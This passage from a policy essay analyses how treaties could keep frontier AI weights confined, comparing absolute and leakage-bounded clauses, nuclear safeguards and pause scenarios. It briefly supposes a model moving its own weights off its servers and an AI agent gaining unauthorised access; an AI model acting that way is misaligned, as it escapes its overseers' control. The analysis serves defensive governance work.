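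They considered other ways to find every copy but thought confinement the most promising. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, but the chips may not be secure enough. The developer could instead run one layer of the model at a monitored site and the rest anywhere, but this fails if someone can reproduce the missing layer. Governments could also restrict what nearly all the world's AI chips may run, but this would probably not work for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. MIRI's *Summary*, a later and less technical version, still says that monitoring every copy may be possible if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres.

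Approving models before use also depends on keeping their weights confined. A developer might have to give an international committee a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular use of a model is safe. But the committee would be approving a model that runs with certain safeguards, and someone who steals the weights can remove those safeguards.

A pause in development also depends on confinement, though less obviously. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a ban on research that makes frontier AI more capable. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop that research but could keep serving their existing models. If those models can do AI research, a stolen copy could continue the banned work. There are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of human experts who can advance the frontier, so inspectors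 could interview many of them, but copies of a model are much easier to hide than people.

The copies might not need much hardware either. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, although testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect.

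One state might also try to control frontier AI alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might not need an international agreement if it kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around weights. It could then regulate frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. This plan depends on confining the weights as much as a treaty does, but the United States would have to convince only itself that they were confined. It could therefore rely on secret tests and a likelihood claim that it never showed to China.

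Other agreements would still work after a leak. A ban on large training runs, for instance, depends on how chips are used, wherever the existing weights are. To enforce one, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of perhaps 128 chips, so that the group can answer customers but can't join a training run elsewhere. The same limit would slow a theft of weights, though probably not enough. If each chip could send 2,000 uncompressed tokens a second, the group could send out the 70-billion-weight model, at one byte per weight, in about a day and a half.

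In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and create a data centre that both sides had checked. They think states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources. The five-year forecast concerns rules for computing in general, so it's only indirect evidence that states could verify within that time that weights stay in a facility.

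### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement that keeps weights in a facility is in force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, two-page document. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee all of these.

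The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, and none of them mentions weights. The closest is a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model that moved its own weights off its servers without permission might violate that promise, but it doesn't cover theft by people.

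The accord also provides no common testing method or auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could ask its auditor to measure a leakage rate, but a rival state would have no right to see the result. The government has not been open about its own rules for frontier models either, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

After their summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which don't mention weights. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

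In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) refers to guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but neither account mentions weights.

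The incident channel could in principle carry a warning about a stolen model. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements still didn't explain in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

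Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. If he is right, a treaty with inspectors inside data centres is a long way off.

### Two draft clauses

No existing treaty supplies wording for confinement, so the two drafts below are only illustrations. An absolute clause needs one line:

> No weights of a listed model shall leave the facility.

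A clause built on a leakage bound is longer:

> No unmonitored path out of the facility shall carry more than the stated rate, and all such paths together shall carry no more than the stated total. The owner shall retire or reclassify each listed model before its theft time runs out.

Theft time is the model's effective size divided by the total leakage rate. To retire a model, the owner destroys every copy, so that a thief who has part of it can't get the rest. To reclassify it, the parties stop relying on its confinement and plan as if a rival had it.

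| Event | Absolute clause | Bounded clause |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find nothing for five years | Doesn't prove that no weights left | Shows compliance if the tests covered every path |
| Inspectors find a hidden channel of 10 bits per second | A breach only if weights went through it | No breach if the total stays within the limit |
| One megabyte of weights turns up abroad | Breach | No breach if it could have leaked within the limit |
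| A technician walks out with a full copy | Breach | Breach |
| Researchers halve the size of a usable copy | No change | The deadline for retirement moves closer |

A host country can't show that it has complied with the absolute clause, because inspectors would have to rule out every leakage path, however slow, and be sure that guards had never missed a drive. Any leak they detected would be a breach, however small. The megabyte in the table is about 0.001% of the 70-billion-weight model and takes less than half an hour to leak at 5 kilobits per second.

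The absolute clause also requires the parties to agree on what "weights" means. If the word covers only the exact file, a thief could argue that a compressed copy doesn't count. If it covers any information about the weights, every answer to a customer breaks the clause, because the model calculates its answers from the weights.

Inspectors can check the bounded clause on the paths they can measure, though they still need guards and searches to stop people from carrying drives out. The parties must also agree in advance on how small a usable copy could be, how long the model must stay protected, and where the perimeter runs.

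The perimeter has to cover every data centre that holds a copy of the model, because a thief can take a different part of the file from each. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites and from other kinds of computing. This separation would make a perimeter easier to draw and reduce the risk of exposing a state's unrelated secrets to inspectors.

The agreed size needs regular revision. Take a model with a trillion weights, a total limit of 5 kilobits per second, and an agreed size of 1.15 bits per weight, the level at which Brown and colleagues got a small model to work well. The theft time is

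1.15 trillion bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 230 million seconds

or about seven years and three months. Suppose that after three years somebody publishes a method that needs only half as many bits. In the worst case the thief has been collecting data at the full rate and can use all of it with the new method. The remaining theft time then drops overnight from more than four years to less than eight months.

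A slightly larger improvement, to 0.4 bits per weight, would shorten the whole theft to two and a half years, so the deadline would already have passed when the parties learned of the method. Revising the treaty then couldn't fix that, so they need a margin from the start. If they assumed a copy could be ten times smaller than any yet shown to work, they would have to either retire the model after about nine months or lower the total limit to 500 bits per second.

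### The case for the absolute clause

If a single copy of a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, negotiators may not want a treaty that accepts even a little leakage, and a legislature may not want to ratify one.

Under the bounded clause, if fragments of a model turned up abroad, the host country could claim that they had leaked within the permitted rate, and the verifier might be unable to prove otherwise. Under the absolute clause, the only dispute would be whether the fragments were genuine. A thief could also use the stated rate to work out how long it would take to extract the weights, though a thief inside the facility could probably measure that anyway.

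An absolute clause would not need revising whenever a laboratory published a better compression method, so a party that wanted to escape its obligations could not do so by stalling a revision.

Other treaties contain absolute promises that nobody can fully verify. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop or use chemical weapons, although no inspector could search every laboratory. The promise still makes a violation easy to condemn. An absolute clause about weights could do the same, as long as nobody mistook it for evidence that the weights were secure.

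### What nuclear safeguards can and cannot teach

Nuclear safeguards have long combined an absolute promise with measurable limits. States without nuclear weapons promise not to divert any civilian nuclear material to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't. But the agency's technical goal is only to detect, in time, the loss of a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

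| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kilograms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kilograms of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kilograms | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kilograms of uranium-235 | One year |

Like a model's effective size, a significant quantity estimates the least that a thief needs. A state that deliberately diverted 7 kilograms of plutonium, which is less than a significant quantity, would still break its promise. Negotiators could treat weights the same way by forbidding each party to remove any, while instructing inspectors to look for unmonitored paths that could together carry more than a stated total. This would give inspectors a task they could finish without permitting any leak.

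The agency's accounting also tolerates uncertainty. Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't rule out a theft there, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

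Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but someone who steals weights takes a copy and leaves the original file unchanged. The material unaccounted for would be zero even after a complete theft, so inspectors have to measure the data leaving the facility instead. The closest equivalent to material unaccounted for is data unaccounted for, meaning outgoing data that no declared calculation explains, which Petrie and Mühlhäuser propose to limit.

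Inspectors also have less time to catch a theft of weights than a diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA's detection goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb, so inspectors who discover a diversion a week later may still have time to act. A thief with a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights can run the model the same day, given enough chips. Inspectors therefore have to notice the theft while it is under way, and a low leakage rate is valuable partly because it gives them longer to do so.

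Significant quantities have also stayed the same for decades, despite complaints that they are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A treaty on weights could not keep its agreed size fixed for that long, because a better compression method might make it wrong within a year.

### How a pause changes the period

Weights usually lose their value as better models appear, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. A successful pause would make weights more like plutonium, because the best existing models would stay the best if nobody were allowed to train a better one. A thief who needed ten years to copy one would still want it at the end, so the facility would have to protect the weights for as long as the agreement lasts.

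For the trillion-weight model at 1.15 bits per weight, extending the period from four months to ten years lowers the permitted total leakage rate from 109 to 3.6 kilobits per second, and a thirty-year pause would lower it to 1.2 kilobits per second. No constant rate is acceptable for a pause with no end date, because any steady leak eventually adds up to a full copy.

The parties also cannot retire the model and move to its successor, because the pause forbids a successor. They could instead allow the owner to train a replacement of equal ability from new random weights. The replacement's weights would differ throughout, so the thief could not combine pieces of the old file with pieces of the new one and would have to start again. But this would permit large training runs during the pause, and the verifier would have to make sure that none of them produced a more capable model. The thief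 would also still have the old pieces and whatever could be made from them.

A pause might slow progress in compression, which would help the defender. Scher informally estimates that banning frontier research would reduce total effort on it to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. But a treaty might not ban compression research, because compression also makes existing models cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues did much of their work on small models, so a secret team could probably continue this research with few chips.

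In other ways a pause would make confinement easier. Developers would have fewer new checkpoints to copy between buildings, and fewer researchers would need access to the weights. Developers could move the most capable models into a few well-built facilities and leave them there. If theft took seven years, as in the example above, they would at least have time to build better shielding.

A pause would also freeze the gap between closed models and those with public weights. If the gap were still about four months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a thief who stole a closed model would gain only four months of progress, but would keep that lead for as long as the pause lasted. Confinement is worthwhile if those four months include a dangerous ability that public models lack, but it comes too late to contain an ability they already have.

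### After a suspected leak

The parties may never see direct evidence of a theft, since copying the weights leaves the originals in place. They might find a watermark in a copy, hear from a whistleblower or notice unusual traffic. Scher and Thiergart also suggest watching for signs that a state is using a more capable model than it has declared, such as unexpected economic gains. They warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. A state might well steal a model for either use.

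A possible leak requires quick action because the theft may still be incomplete. The host can cut the outgoing connections, replace the encryption keys and check who has entered the building. Records kept under a clause that bounds the leakage rate then help the parties estimate how much could have been taken. Suppose inspectors discover an unfiltered cable that could carry 50 kilobits per second, and their last inspection shows that it has been there for 30 days at most. No more than 16 gigabytes can have left through it, or about 11% of the trillion-weight model at 1.15 bits per weight. The parties could close the path and lower their estimate of how long it would take to steal the rest of the model, without assuming that a rival already has all of it.

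If the host refuses to cooperate, the verifier needs a right to inspect other sites. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so the convention is a weak guide to how a government would respond to inspectors looking for a stolen model.

Penalties should depend on who took the weights. An absolute clause puts a host in breach whether it cheated by secretly sending a copy to its own military or was robbed by a third country, even if the robbed host did everything the treaty required. That gives the robbed host a reason to keep quiet during the hours when a warning would be most useful. A treaty with either clause could reduce this problem by making prompt reporting a separate duty and punishing concealment more severely than the leak.

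*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care enforce their rules. Its strictest proposal for AI developers includes mandatory incident reports, plans to correct failures, graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of violations. These measures depend on a government that can compel a company to comply. Two rival states have no authority above them, so any penalty would have to be one that a state could impose on the other, such as suspending its own obligations or withdrawing access to chips.

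Once the parties have to assume that someone else holds a complete copy of the weights, they can't get it back and can only limit what the holder does with it. They can search harder for undeclared chips, because someone with few chips can run only a few copies of a large model. The developer can also use its own copy to look for software flaws that the holder might exploit with the stolen one, and warn the organisations at risk.

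If a model were stolen, the parties would also have to decide whether to keep the agreement. A rule that depended on knowing every running copy would no longer work for the stolen model, though it could still work for others. A limit on new training runs would still be useful, because it would prohibit the thief from building on the stolen model at any declared site. Negotiators could make the agreement easier to save by writing these rules as separate obligations, so that one theft didn't release every party from all of them.
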